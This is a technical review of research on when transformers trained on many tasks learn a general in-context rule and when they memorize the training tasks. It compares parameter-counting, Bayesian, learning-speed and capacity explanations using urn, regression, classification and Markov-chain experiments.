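The add-one rule contains no facts about particular urns, but an untrained network does not compute it either. Cagnetta and Christensen place it in a family of rules that turn colour counts into predictions by a linear map:

probability of colour a ∝ Σ_b A_ab n_b + c_a

Here n_b is the count of colour b, and the entries of the V × V table A determine how strongly each colour's count affects the prediction for every colour. In the add-one rule, A has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every c_a is 1. The family has V² + V − 1 free parameters, or roughly V², regardless of the number of urns. The memorizing predictor is not in this family, because its urn weights depend exponentially on the counts.

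By the same rule of half a parameter per draw, a learner that fits this family to data has an excess loss of about V²/(2NT) over the add-one rule. The rule is worth having once this excess is smaller than the gain over guessing 1/V for every colour. That gain is

G = ln V − (the add-one rule's average loss per draw)

It equals the average information that the context gives about the next draw. Setting the excess equal to the gain gives the second data scale:

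N_icl = V²/(2TG)

With 32 colours and 128 draws, a uniform guess has a loss of 3.466 nats. The add-one rule's exact average loss is 3.234 nats, so G is 0.232 nats and

N_icl = 1,024/(2 × 128 × 0.232) ≈ 17 sequences

With 17 sequences, the learner has data from at most 17 of the 512 urns. It can learn the general rule long before it has enough data to memorize the list of urns.

### When the general rule comes first

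The general rule appears first if N_icl is well below N_spec. Substituting the two formulas and cancelling gives the condition

D ≫ V/(2G)

In the example, the threshold V/(2G) is about 69 urns. The 512 urns are 7.4 times the threshold, and the window for the general rule runs from about 17 to about 128 sequences. Each added urn widens the window, because N_spec grows in proportion to D and N_icl does not depend on D. Longer sequences lower the threshold, because a longer context gives more information about the next draw. As T grows, G approaches 0.407 nats for 32 colours and the threshold falls towards 39 urns.

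Cagnetta and Christensen give a separate reason why training on very few urns cannot lead to the general rule. The memorizing predictor outputs a weighted average of the D known compositions, so its predictions vary in at most D − 1 independent directions, while the add-one rule's predictions vary in V − 1. A learner that stays close to the best predictor for its training urns can therefore imitate the add-one rule only if there are at least as many urns as colours.

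The value 69 is the number of tasks above which a general phase should appear at all as the training set grows. Most of the measured thresholds for regression are not comparable with it, because they give the number of tasks that separates memorizing from generalizing networks at a fixed amount of training. The theoretical value of that threshold comes from solving N_spec for D, which gives D ≈ NT/V. For 12,800 sequences, this is about 51,000 urns, and it doubles if the data double.

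Both scales come from comparing current losses. A learner that minimized total code length would also count past losses, so it would switch to the memorizing predictor later than this comparison implies, only after the better predictions had saved as much code length as learning the list added. That added length grows like ln N, as does the penalty in the free energy formula.

### Tests on one-block transformers

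Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers that had one attention head followed by one small feed-forward network, with about 50,000 to 3 million weights in total. The transformers had no positional encodings, since the order of draws carries no information about the urn. Each data point is the average of four runs with different urns, training sequences and starting weights.

To compare settings, the researchers rescaled the loss on training urns so that a uniform guess scored 1 and the memorizing predictor scored 0. The loss curves for twelve combinations of V and D lay far apart when plotted against the number of sequences, but fell onto a single curve when plotted against NT/(DV), the number of draws per parameter. The tail of that curve declined in inverse proportion to the number of draws per parameter, which matches the law. Runs with 128, 256 and 512 draws per sequence also fell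 onto one curve.

The linear dependence on D is informative because other ways of learning the urns need more data. Classical spectral methods reconstruct the compositions from how often pairs of colours occur together. Cagnetta and Christensen estimate that these methods need a number of samples proportional to D²V when there are no more urns than colours. Doubling the number of urns would then quadruple the data they need, whereas it only doubled the data the transformers needed.

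For networks trained on many urns, the loss on new urns first fell, then rose steeply when the number of sequences reached about DV/T. The early fall occurred at the same amount of data regardless of the number of training urns. The early parts of the curves for different V and T also coincided when the number of sequences was divided by V²/G. For this last comparison, Cagnetta and Christensen measured each network at the point in training when it did best on new urns. The comparison therefore shows how much data makes the general rule learnable, but not that networks would still use the rule at the end of training.

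Overlapping curves confirm how the data requirement varies with D, V and T, but they are weaker evidence of its absolute size, because the early curves would overlap equally well if the general rule needed 2V² or ½V² parameters.

Tuning and extra data also helped the networks. For every combination of V, D, T and N, Cagnetta and Christensen chose the model width, batch size, learning rate and length of training that gave the lowest loss on fresh sequences from the training urns. With 32 colours, the grid of widths, batch sizes and learning rates has 60 combinations. The selected width grew with the number of urns, so these results do not describe a network of fixed size. Choosing settings and stopping points required 32,768 validation sequences, many times the number in the smaller training sets. Early stopping keeps the version of the network with the lowest validation loss, so it also selects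 whichever solution currently predicts best. This may explain part of the agreement with a theory that compares current losses.

These precautions suit the experiment's purpose, which was to find out what the data permit when neither model size nor training procedure is a limit. An untuned network, however, could memorize much later than N_spec.

### Does a transformer pay for V² parameters?

Cagnetta and Christensen prove that each of the two predictors is optimal for its task and that excess loss equals mutual information. They also prove the D(V − 1)/(2NT) law under stated conditions and for large N. They prove only a narrower version of the general rule, that a learner fitting the family of linear maps has excess loss proportional to its number of free parameters. They acknowledge that applying this result to a trained transformer is heuristic.

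A transformer has tens of thousands of weights or more and can compute many functions besides linear maps. V² is also not the only reasonable parameter count. The add-one rule treats all colours alike, so a learner with that symmetry built in would have to find only one number, the amount to add to each count, and its complexity penalty would be close to zero. V² is appropriate if the network has to learn separately how each colour's count affects each colour's probability. This is plausible for a transformer, which learns a separate vector for every colour, and the scaling of the early curves with V²/G supports it.

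Singular learning theory already gives reason to doubt that raw parameter counts measure complexity. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* reaches a similar conclusion from information theory, arguing that the density of models around the true one determines complexity.

Turnbull and Simon predict how much data each solution needs without assigning it a parameter count. Their theory of kernel machines, like the urn theory, has no constants fitted to the course of training. In one example, with 16 regression tasks in five dimensions and seven examples per context, the kernel machine first learns the average of the training tasks, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the memorizing predictor as the number of training contexts grows. Calculated and measured errors agreed closely up to 50,000 contexts, the limit of the experiments, and the calculation extends to 10¹².

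A simple count also cannot explain their transformer experiment, in which memorization happened at different times for task sets of equal size. Cagnetta and Christensen drew all their urns from one flat distribution, so their experiments could not reveal such an effect.

### What the memorizing predictor stores

The parameter count supports Cagnetta and Christensen's objection to the word "memorizing". In the example, 12,800 training sequences contain 1.6 million draws, which the memorizing predictor summarizes in about 16,000 numbers. Cagnetta and Christensen measured the loss on fresh sequences, so the falling curves show a form of generalization, though only within the training urns.

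The term "specialised" comes from research on teacher–student networks, in which one network learns to imitate another. In that research, specialisation means that the student's individual units come to match the teacher's. Here, it means that the network's internal representation comes to match the D urns that generate the data.

### Enough data, but still no memorizing

Cagnetta and Christensen's law describes training on a finite dataset, which a network may go through many times before early stopping. Wurgaft and colleagues instead generated new sequences at every step, and the law shows how far their networks were from running short of data.

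In the urn experiments with eight colours, each network trained for 100,000 steps on 6.4 million sequences of 128 draws. A list of 4,096 urns has 28,672 free parameters, so an ideal learner's excess loss at the end of the run would be about 0.00002 nats per draw. The memorizing predictor beats the add-one rule by at least 0.007 nats per draw, about 400 times that excess loss. The networks trained on many urns therefore had more than enough data to memorize them, but they behaved like the add-one rule.

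The regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues shows the same mismatch. If the parametric law carries over to regression, estimating a list of 32,768 tasks from the data in their baseline run would add about 0.001 nats per sequence to the loss, while memorizing them would lower it by at least 5 nats. Cagnetta and Christensen expect networks to return to memorizing as the data grow, unless model size or the training budget prevents it. They leave the course of training to future work, but in these two experiments the course of training or the size of the network, rather than a shortage of data, must have kept the networks from memorizing.

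## Competition between circuits that learn at different speeds

A network with more than enough data to memorize its training tasks may still generalize because it learns the general method first. Training changes the weights only in response to errors, so once one method predicts well, few errors remain to help the network learn another. On this view, the threshold depends on how long each method takes to learn, and explaining it doesn't require a tradeoff between loss and complexity.

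Nguyen and Reddy (2024) give the most detailed version in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They used a noise-free form of the classification problem described earlier, in which a network either recalls an item's label from its weights or copies it from the matching item in the context. Each of the D items is a list of 63 numbers with one of two random labels. Each training sequence shows 100 of them with their labels, followed by the unlabelled one.

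The last item is an exact copy of one in the context, so copying always gives the right label. Recall does too, once the network has memorized every item. Both methods can therefore reach zero loss, which removes the loss gap that drives memorization in the tradeoff accounts.

Nguyen and Reddy found a threshold in the number of training items for networks with one attention layer followed by a three-layer feed-forward network. They tested whether the networks could copy labels from the context for new items, and whether they could recall labels for training items whose match was missing from the context. Networks trained on far fewer than 10,000 items recalled labels but did not learn to copy them, while networks trained on far more copied labels but could not recall them.

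### Two circuits and one error signal

Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified network from two separate circuits to explain the threshold. The feed-forward circuit receives only the final item and produces a score for its label. The attention circuit compares the final item with those in the context and produces a second score. The network adds the scores and converts the total into a probability.

The attention circuit has only two adjustable numbers. One, written here as a, controls how strongly attention favours the matching item. The other, u, controls how much the retrieved label counts. Early in training, gradient descent changes them at the rates

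du/dt = (c₁/T)(e^a − c₂u)

da/dt = (c₁/T) · u · e^a

T is the number of labelled items in the context. The quantity c₁ is the average probability that the feed-forward circuit gives to the wrong label. It starts at ½ and falls towards zero as the circuit memorizes the items. The quantity c₂ also depends only on the feed-forward circuit and lies between 0 and 1.

Both rates contain the factor 1/T because attention starts spread evenly over the context, so the matching item contributes only about a hundredth of what the circuit retrieves. Increasing *u* makes *a* grow faster, and increasing *a* makes both grow faster. Copying therefore stays near chance for a long time and then improves abruptly.

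The feed-forward circuit affects copying only through c₁ and c₂. As it memorizes more items, c₁ falls and the attention circuit learns more slowly. If it finishes memorizing before copying starts to improve quickly, no errors remain and copying never develops. The attention circuit has almost no effect on the feed-forward circuit at first, because it barely changes the loss until it develops.

With an unlimited supply of items, the feed-forward circuit can't memorize anything and c₁ stays at ½. Starting from u = 0 and a small initial value a₀, the time needed to learn copying is then

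t_copy ≈ T√(2π) · e^(−a₀)

For 100 context items and a₀ = 0, this is 251 units of time. Time is proportional to training steps, but the theory does not specify the conversion factor. Small differences in the starting weights change the time to 227 for a₀ = 0.1 and 277 for a₀ = −0.1.

With a limited set of items, copying takes off only when twice the accumulated value of c₁ reaches the same total of 251. Suppose, for illustration, that c₁ falls as ½e^(−t/τ), where a larger τ means slower memorizing. Twice its accumulated value then never exceeds τ, so copying never develops if τ = 200. It takes about 290 units of time if τ = 1,000 and about 540 if τ = 300. It takes more than 1,000 units only if τ is between 251 and 256. Networks close to the threshold should therefore learn to copy fairly soon or not at all.

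### A threshold where the learning times are equal

Nguyen and Reddy define the memorizing time as twice the total of c₁ over unlimited training. They measured it by training feed-forward networks on their own, with 500 to 50,000 items. The time grew roughly as D^0.7, where D is the number of items, so doubling D multiplied it by about 1.6. They know of no theory that predicts this exponent.

The copying time does not depend on D. The threshold D* is the number of items at which the two times are equal:

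D* ∝ (T · e^(−a₀))^(1/0.7) ≈ T^1.43 · e^(−1.43a₀)

Doubling the context length should thus raise the threshold about 2.7 times. To test this, Nguyen and Reddy trained the full one-layer transformer with many combinations of context length and item count. The measured exponent was 1.41. The agreement is impressive because the exponent 0.7 came from networks with no attention and no context. But the theory doesn't determine the constant of proportionality, so it predicts how the threshold changes with context length but not its value of near 10,000 items.

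The prediction of two distinct outcomes also held. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with different random seeds at 9,666 items, very close to the threshold. Some networks learned to copy early, others still had not learned to copy when training stopped after about 450,000 steps, and few fell in between.

Nguyen and Reddy also tested the effect of a weak statistical cue in the training sequences. A hundred random labels rarely split exactly in half, and the final item is slightly more likely to carry the majority label. This cue pushes u upwards, which happens to lead to copying. When they removed the cue by giving every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, far fewer networks learned to copy and the threshold rose greatly, although copying was still a perfect solution.

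They also tested whether the circuits' scores simply add. If they do, then while copying dominates, the loss on training items without a match in the context should be about −½ times the logarithm of the loss on new items with a match. For example, a loss of 0.01 nats on new items implies 2.3 nats on unmatched training items. The measured losses stayed close to this curve in networks that later lost the ability to copy. Networks lost this ability only with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, and the decay had to be stronger in the attention layer than in the feed-forward network. In the simplified network without weight decay, memorizing continues very slowly and copying remains.

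### Strategies that share parts

Treating the circuits as independent works for this small network, but it can fail in others. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found two strategies in a two-layer transformer that compete for one layer and share the other.

The networks had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from the same class as one of them. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training. The networks first learned to copy the label of the matching character. Later they switched to a hybrid strategy, recalling the right label from their weights but producing it only if it also appeared in the context. When it didn't appear there, they did barely better than chance.

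In both strategies, the second layer finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. The strategies differ in the first layer, where attention moves from the preceding item to the current one. Singh and colleagues checked this by inserting the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the same network. This hardly changed the network's behaviour, except at the very beginning of training.

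The sharing makes copying faster to learn. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, training stalled for a long time. Networks learned copying quickly when given second-layer weights from a finished ordinary run, which by then used the hybrid strategy. Weights from networks trained only on the hybrid strategy also helped, if taken after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, returning a network to the ordinary data no longer produced copying.

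This is a problem for any calculation that compares the two strategies' learning times after measuring each in isolation. For these networks, it would greatly overestimate how long copying takes to learn when the hybrid strategy develops alongside it. Singh and colleagues did not locate a task-diversity threshold in their experiments, so the size of the resulting error is unknown.

They summarized the interaction in a toy model with the loss

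(E_copy + μ) × E_hybrid + α × overlap

E_copy and E_hybrid measure how far the copying and hybrid strategies are from completion. The strategies share two of their three vectors. The third has 20 components for copying and 160 for the hybrid, which makes the hybrid slower to learn. The constant μ gives the hybrid a lower final loss, and α penalizes the presence of both strategies. Copying appears first and then vanishes when μ and α are both 0.1, but it stays when μ is zero.

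In real networks, copying may be at a disadvantage because the matching character in the context is a different drawing from the query. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by using the same image for both. Copying then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. The strategy that was learned faster thus appeared first, and whether it lasted depended on the difference in final performance.

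### Tasks that appear at different rates

A network gets more chances to memorize a common task than a rare one, so a single data set can have many thresholds. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed a model that either recalls a label or infers it from the context, using whichever method has the lower expected error on each input.

For an input seen n times, with V possible labels, a standard estimator keeps the excess loss of recall to at most about

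(V − 1)/2 × (ln n)/n

With ten labels, this is 0.21 nats after 100 examples and 0.004 nats after 10,000. The error of the context-based method depends on how many irrelevant labels the context contains, and it does not shrink as n grows. If the labels are predictable enough, recall therefore takes over at some n, which common inputs reach first. Chan and colleagues also proved that standard gradient-based methods can learn to choose between the two predictors almost as well as if the better one were known in advance.

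If all D tasks are equally common, each appears N/D times in N training sequences. If recall becomes the better method after n* examples of a task, the threshold is D = N/n*, so doubling the data doubles the threshold. The parameter count for urns also gave a threshold proportional to the amount of data.

Chan and colleagues tested the model on two-layer transformers with five common classes, which supplied 90% of the examples, and five rare ones. The training sets held between 64 and about a million examples. As the sets grew, the networks stopped using the context, and they did so earlier for common classes. At intermediate sizes, a single network recalled the labels of common classes and inferred those of rare ones from the context. Raising the number of rare classes to 95 prolonged the use of context. Doubling the input noise made recall harder, and the networks kept using the context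 even with the largest training set.

Every network trained for 50,000 steps, so these experiments varied how much data each class supplied but not how long the circuits had to form. The results therefore support an explanation based on the circuits' relative errors more than one based on which circuit forms first. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the home towns of eight people, then gave it prompts that placed those people elsewhere. The original model always followed the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the memorized town.

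### Four algorithms for Markov chains

When there are more than two candidate methods, a theory must also explain the order in which they appear. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 ten-state Markov chains. They compared the networks with the four predictors described earlier: one general and one memorizing predictor based on overall frequencies, and one of each based on transitions.

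Two tests can distinguish these predictors using only the network's outputs. Shuffling the context destroys information about transitions but preserves the overall frequencies, so it harms only a network that uses transitions. To detect memorizing, Park and colleagues gave the network a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of new random chains.

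They then measured the mixture directly, using a method they call linear interpolation of algorithms. For each number of chains and each point in training, they found the four non-negative weights, adding up to one, that brought the predictors' weighted average closest to the network's output. The fits used only sequences from training chains, yet the same weights predicted how the network's error on new chains would fall and later rise. The mixture therefore describes these networks well, but it does not explain why the weights take the values they do. The three-constant Bayesian formula of Wurgaft and colleagues later replaced the separate fits with a single rule for the two-predictor case.

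After 839 training steps, the error on new chains dropped sharply at about 64 chains. Several design choices changed the outcome:

- A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains, about 1,024, before the transition-based general rule appeared. Park and colleagues see no reason why a wider network could not implement this rule, and conclude that memorizing develops faster in it.
- A different way of encoding positions greatly delayed the general rule. With 128 chains, the network then memorized from overall frequencies long before it used transitions.
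- Giving the network each transition as a single input symbol eliminated the stage of memorizing from overall frequencies. The network no longer had to learn to link neighbouring states before it could use transitions.

The last two changes affect how easily a transformer can build each of the four ideal predictors, but they don't alter the predictors or the chains.

Park and colleagues also reduced the number of states to two and found that networks almost never learned the general rule, even when trained on 2,048 chains. They attribute this to how easily a network can store two-state chains. But a sequence of 512 states contains only about 5 nats of information about such a chain, less than the 7.6 nats needed to identify one of 2,048. The memorizing and general predictors therefore give nearly the same answers, so it is hard to tell from a network's behaviour which one it uses.

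Gibson and colleagues searched for the circuit behind each predictor by replacing the signal from one connection at a time with an average and measuring how much the output changed. The transition-based general rule uses a circuit called an induction head. The first attention layer records, at each state, which state came before it. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them.

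The memorizing circuit also starts by pairing neighbouring states, but its second attention layer averages over the whole sequence instead of searching for matches. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and a feed-forward network converts it into that chain's transition probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced a sequence's task vector with one from a different chain, the network's predictions followed that chain.

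### Changing the speed of one circuit

Gibson and colleagues put the lower threshold for these networks at about 94 chains, between the 64 and 128 of the earlier study. Below it, the networks start to memorize before an induction head can form. Above it, the induction head forms first, and the time it takes to form does not depend on the number of chains. When they trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different seeds, each network either formed the general circuit early or had not formed it by the end of training at 50,000 steps, as in the classification problem.

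Their explanation uses a gate that mixes the predictions of two circuits:

prediction = g · P₁ + (1 − g) · P₂

Training raises g when the first circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability than the second does. The gate also scales each circuit's gradient, so at g = 0.9 the first circuit's gradient is weighted nine times as heavily as the second's. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can become permanent, even when the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

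Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit learned. First, they weakened the gradients that train the first attention layer to attend to the previous state, which slowed only the general circuit. This doesn't change what a network with given weights computes, but the threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they gave the second feed-forward network the identity of the training chain that had produced the sequence. This sped up memorizing, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

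The gradient experiment is clearer evidence that speed is a cause than the experiment that supplies the chain's identity. Supplying the identity also makes memorizing simpler and more accurate, so a tradeoff between loss and complexity would also predict a higher threshold.

Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to eight adjustable numbers plus its positional preferences to find out what determines how quickly the general circuit forms. The circuit starts to form because of weak statistical biases in the sequences. For instance, a state is slightly more likely than usual to recur two steps later, which encourages attention to the previous state. Like the majority-label cue in the classification problem, this bias plays no part in the finished solution. The theory predicts a formation time proportional to T/ln T when the network predicts only the end of each sequence, so increasing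 T from 512 to 1,024 states should make the circuit take 1.8 times as long to form. Experiments with plain gradient descent confirmed this scaling, but more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings introduced effects that the theory does not capture.

The upper threshold comes from a limit on how many chains the network can memorize, not from learning speed. Between the two thresholds, the delay before memorizing rose steeply with the number of chains, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolated that it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks had memorized, put the limit at about 5,000. They trace the limit mainly to the feed-forward network that turns task vectors into transition probabilities. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from that network lowered the limit tenfold.

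### Where speed and complexity predict different thresholds

An explanation based on learning speed and a Bayesian one can describe the same behaviour. For example, Wurgaft and colleagues' Bayesian formula also fits a noisy version of the classification problem well. Only some experiments can distinguish the two explanations.

| Change | If speed sets the threshold | If loss and compressed length set it | Observed |
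|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks | Memorizing takes longer, which favours generalizing | The list gets longer and the loss gap usually shrinks, which favours generalizing | Networks generalize |
| Wider network | Memorizing speeds up and the threshold rises | The threshold rises if the fitted complexity penalty falls | Threshold rises (Park and colleagues; Wurgaft and colleagues) |
| New random starting weights | Either outcome near the threshold | The same mixture in every network | Either outcome (Nguyen and Reddy; Gibson and colleagues) |
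| Weaker gradients for the general circuit | Threshold rises | No change | Threshold doubles (Gibson and colleagues) |
| Equal numbers of each label | Threshold rises | No change | Threshold rises greatly (Nguyen and Reddy) |

The gradient experiment is hard to reconcile with any account based only on the finished solutions. Weaker gradients don't change a solution's loss or its compressed length. They also don't change the loss surface, so the local learning coefficient stays the same and the free energy formula predicts no shift either. Wurgaft and colleagues could fit new constants to the altered networks, but the formula gives no reason to expect the constants to change.

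The Bayesian formula also predicts the wrong method for Nguyen and Reddy's classification problem. With a loss gap of zero, the formula contains only its complexity term and favours whichever method has the shorter description. A list of 5,000 items holds 315,000 numbers, which take far longer to describe than a short program for copying a label, so the formula predicts copying, but the real networks memorized. Even the fivefold correction that Wurgaft and colleagues applied to the code size of copying is much too small to change this prediction.

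The speed account fits some other results less well. The regression networks of Carroll and colleagues all started from the same weights, yet some ended up between the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured gradual changes in regression and urn tasks. A weighted mixture describes these networks better than a race with a single winner. The difference may come from how the general method develops, since Gibson and colleagues expect a sharp threshold when one of the competing circuits forms abruptly.

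The accounts also treat the amount of training, N, differently. Nguyen and Reddy's formula does not include N, because the race between circuits happens only once, however long training continues. In the Bayesian formula, the threshold rises with N because evidence for memorizing keeps accumulating. Both accounts can be right about different stages of training. The experiments of Singh and colleagues fit this division, since copying came first because it was learned faster, but lasted only when the hybrid strategy did not achieve lower loss.

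### Whether slow learning is a complexity cost

Speed and simplicity are the same thing if simplicity is defined as having a short prequential code, because a predictor has a short code if a learner needs few examples to learn it. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) makes the same connection through the marginal likelihood, the probability that a Bayesian model assigns to a whole data set. The negative logarithm of this probability is the prequential code length.

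This equivalence holds for exact Bayesian updating, with speed counted in examples. It does not hold when speed means the number of examples or steps needed to reach a low loss. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) disputes the link between training speed and generalization. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a model that converges later can still have the higher marginal likelihood if its first predictions are better.

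Suppose one model has a loss of 1 nat on each of the first ten items and 0.1 nats on each of the next ten, for a total of 11 nats. Another has a loss of 3 nats on each of the first five items and 0.1 nats on each of the remaining fifteen, for a total of 16.5 nats. The second model reaches the lower loss after half as many items, but its total code length is greater.

The learning times in Nguyen and Reddy resemble a complexity penalty in one respect. The memorizing time grows with the number of items, like the length of a list, while the copying time stays fixed, like the length of a general rule. The exponent of 0.7 also resembles the power β that Wurgaft and colleagues apply to compressed length. But the copying time depends on the context length, the starting weights and a cue in the label counts, none of which affects how complicated the finished circuit is. Learning speed therefore seems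 to depend on both the complexity of a solution and incidental details of how gradient descent reaches it.

Learning speed can also matter in a learner without circuits, since Turnbull and Simon found the effect of task diversity in their kernel machines too. As the number of regression tasks grows, the task vectors spread more evenly across directions, and their higher-order statistics move closer to those of a normal distribution. The components that only a memorizing predictor uses become weaker, so the machine needs more data to learn them. On this account, memorizing slows down because the signal that identifies the particular tasks fades, and not simply because there are more tasks. This would explain why their transformers memorized some sets of 256 tasks much later than others. A law such as D^0.7, which depends only on the number of items, gives the same memorizing time for all of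 those sets.

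## Model capacity and regularization

The explanations so far assume that a network could memorize its training tasks, and account for why it doesn't. A simpler explanation is that the network lacks the capacity to memorize them all. It has a fixed number of weights, while the number of tasks grows with D, so at some point the tasks no longer fit and the network has to lower its loss in another way. Elmoznino and colleagues suggested this explanation for the regression threshold. Carroll and colleagues list it as one possible reason why their networks trained on many tasks never move away from the ridge solution.

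Some limit of this kind must exist. As Carroll and colleagues point out, dMMSE can compete with ridge only if the network approximates dMMSE well enough to reach a lower loss, and every network will fail to do so if the list of tasks is long enough. Researchers disagree about whether the measured thresholds are near that limit. Experiments that change the network's size, the penalty on its weights or the amount of information in each task help settle this.

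### How many weights per stored number?

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) defines capacity as the largest data set that a model can memorize completely. The data are three-part facts, such as a country, the relation "capital" and a city. The network has memorized a fact if its most probable answer to the first two parts is the third. The method searches over many training settings, so it measures what a network can store when training suits memorizing. In one ordinary run, a network may fail to memorize a data set well below its capacity. Nguyen and Reddy's threshold, for example, rose greatly when they balanced the labels in each context, even though they didn't change the network.

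A comparable test for regression would give the network each task's index instead of examples of the task, and find the longest list of tasks it can learn. A rougher check compares the number of weights with the length of the list at the threshold. By the standard count for its architecture, the 8-layer network of Raventós and colleagues has about 1.57 million weights. Its threshold lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks of eight numbers each, which gives 6 to 12 weights per number. The 4-layer network has about 197,000 weights and a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which also gives 6 to 12 weights per number. The number of weights and the threshold range are both eight times larger for the 8-layer network.

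A storage limit would produce this pattern. The ratio is also plausible, since a network needs some of its weights to compare the context with the list. But the pattern does not hold in other networks.

### Changing the size of the network

Raventós and colleagues varied depth and width separately. In the 4-layer network, adding layers or widening the internal representation raised the threshold. In the 8-layer network, widening the representation had no visible effect, even though doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. The researchers hypothesize that capacity affects the threshold only up to a certain network size, and that the larger network is past it. If so, something other than storage sets the larger network's threshold, and the factor of eight is partly a coincidence.

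A third network supports this reading. For their experiments on dimension, Raventós and colleagues used a 12-layer network with a wider representation and about 9.4 million weights, six times as many as the 8-layer network. Its threshold for eight-dimensional tasks was still only about 2¹⁴. However, they also trained it with a lower learning rate, which confounds the comparison.

Carroll and colleagues repeated their regression experiment with three smaller versions of their 2-layer transformer, and the threshold fell only slightly. The narrowest version had a quarter of the width, a single attention head and roughly a sixteenth of the weights. The main network also had plenty of room to store the tasks, with more than 900 weights for each of the 2,896 numbers in a list of 362 tasks. The 4-layer network of Raventós and colleagues has far fewer weights, but with 2,048 tasks it still moved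 towards dMMSE when given more data.

Limited storage is therefore unlikely to explain the threshold that Carroll and colleagues measured, although they do not rule it out. Besides storing the vectors, a 2-layer network must also compare a context with every task, and it may lack the depth to do this for a long list.

Depth does not affect every kind of threshold. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of task vectors and the range of directions they covered. Networks began to solve tasks far outside the training range once the training tasks covered an angle of about 120 degrees, and adding layers did not change that threshold.

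### Does a falling β explain the effect of width?

Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward networks inside their transformers and found that wider networks memorized more. Their Bayesian formula reproduced this shift when they fitted its constants separately at each width. The fitted exponent β, which controls how strongly the formula penalizes compressed length, fell exponentially as the width grew. The researchers suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less.

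On its own, this comes close to restating the result in different terms. The compressed lengths and the loss gap are the same for every network, so only the three fitted constants can change with width. A wider network memorizes more tasks, and the formula represents this with a smaller β.

The formula can also account for a large effect with a small change in β. In the earlier example with eight-colour urns, the threshold after 100,000 steps was about 145 urns when β was 0.5. Lowering β to 0.45, with everything else fixed, raises the threshold to about 280.

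Because the decline is regular, one could fit the exponential curve to a few widths and use it to forecast the boundary for a width left out of the fit. But Wurgaft and colleagues do not derive the curve, and it can't continue indefinitely. As β approaches zero, the complexity penalty disappears, and very wide networks should memorize almost at once. Raventós and colleagues saw no rise in the threshold when they widened their 8-layer network, though they changed a different part of the network and used a different criterion.

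An independent measurement of the memorizing solution's complexity could help show whether the decline in β explains the effect of width or only relabels it. For instance, if the local learning coefficient of memorizing networks fell with width at the rate that β implies, the decline in β would describe a property of the networks and not only of the fit. Without such a measurement, the result fits other accounts equally well. A wider network has more capacity to store the list of training tasks, and Park and colleagues concluded that it also memorizes faster.

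### Penalizing large weights

Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, over three orders of magnitude in the 8-layer network. The threshold fell consistently, extending the range of task counts in which more data favoured the general solution. However, that solution became less accurate, as networks above the threshold ended up further from ridge. They suggest that training itself may implicitly regularize networks towards ridge when there is no weight decay.

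A storage limit predicts the direction of this effect if small weights can hold less information. The free energy formula can predict it too, because weight decay in effect adds a penalty for large weights to each solution's loss. The threshold then falls if memorizing needs larger weights than ridge regression does, which is plausible for a solution that stores thousands of vectors but does not follow from the formula. Weight decay may also change the complexity term, because it removes some of the free directions that lower the local learning coefficient, such as doubling one weight while halving another.

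If learning speed sets the threshold, the effect of weight decay depends on which circuit it slows more. In Nguyen and Reddy's networks, decay that was stronger in the attention layer had the opposite effect and led networks to lose the general method. Explanations based on compressed length make no prediction, because weight decay doesn't change either predictor's program. None of these accounts predicts how far the threshold will fall.

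### More dimensions, longer lists

The dimension experiment of Raventós and colleagues provides the clearest evidence against a simple storage limit. The threshold rose from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. Each task also contains more numbers as the dimension rises, so the task lists at these thresholds hold about 131,000, 524,000 and 2.1 million numbers.

The threshold doubled with each doubling of the dimension, whereas it would have halved if the network could store only a fixed quantity of numbers. In 8 dimensions, the network stopped favouring dMMSE when the task list contained one-sixteenth as many numbers as it did at the threshold in 32 dimensions, so the network probably had plenty of room to store more.

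If its constants stay the same, the Bayesian formula correctly predicts that the threshold rises with dimension. With 16,384 tasks, going from 8 to 16 dimensions roughly doubles the length of the task list but raises the lower limit on the loss gap from about 5.7 to 21 nats per sequence, so the advantage of memorizing grows faster than its complexity penalty. How far the threshold rises depends on the constants, which Wurgaft and colleagues fit separately for each dimension.

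Cagnetta and Christensen's parameter-counting argument predicts no change in the threshold. Their formula, if carried over from urns to regression, puts the threshold at about NT/d, and the context length T grew in proportion to d in this experiment, so the two cancel. The formula also predicts a threshold of about 256 million tasks, which is thousands of times too high. Nguyen and Reddy's theory would suggest a rise, because longer contexts slow down the general method, but it covers classification, not regression.

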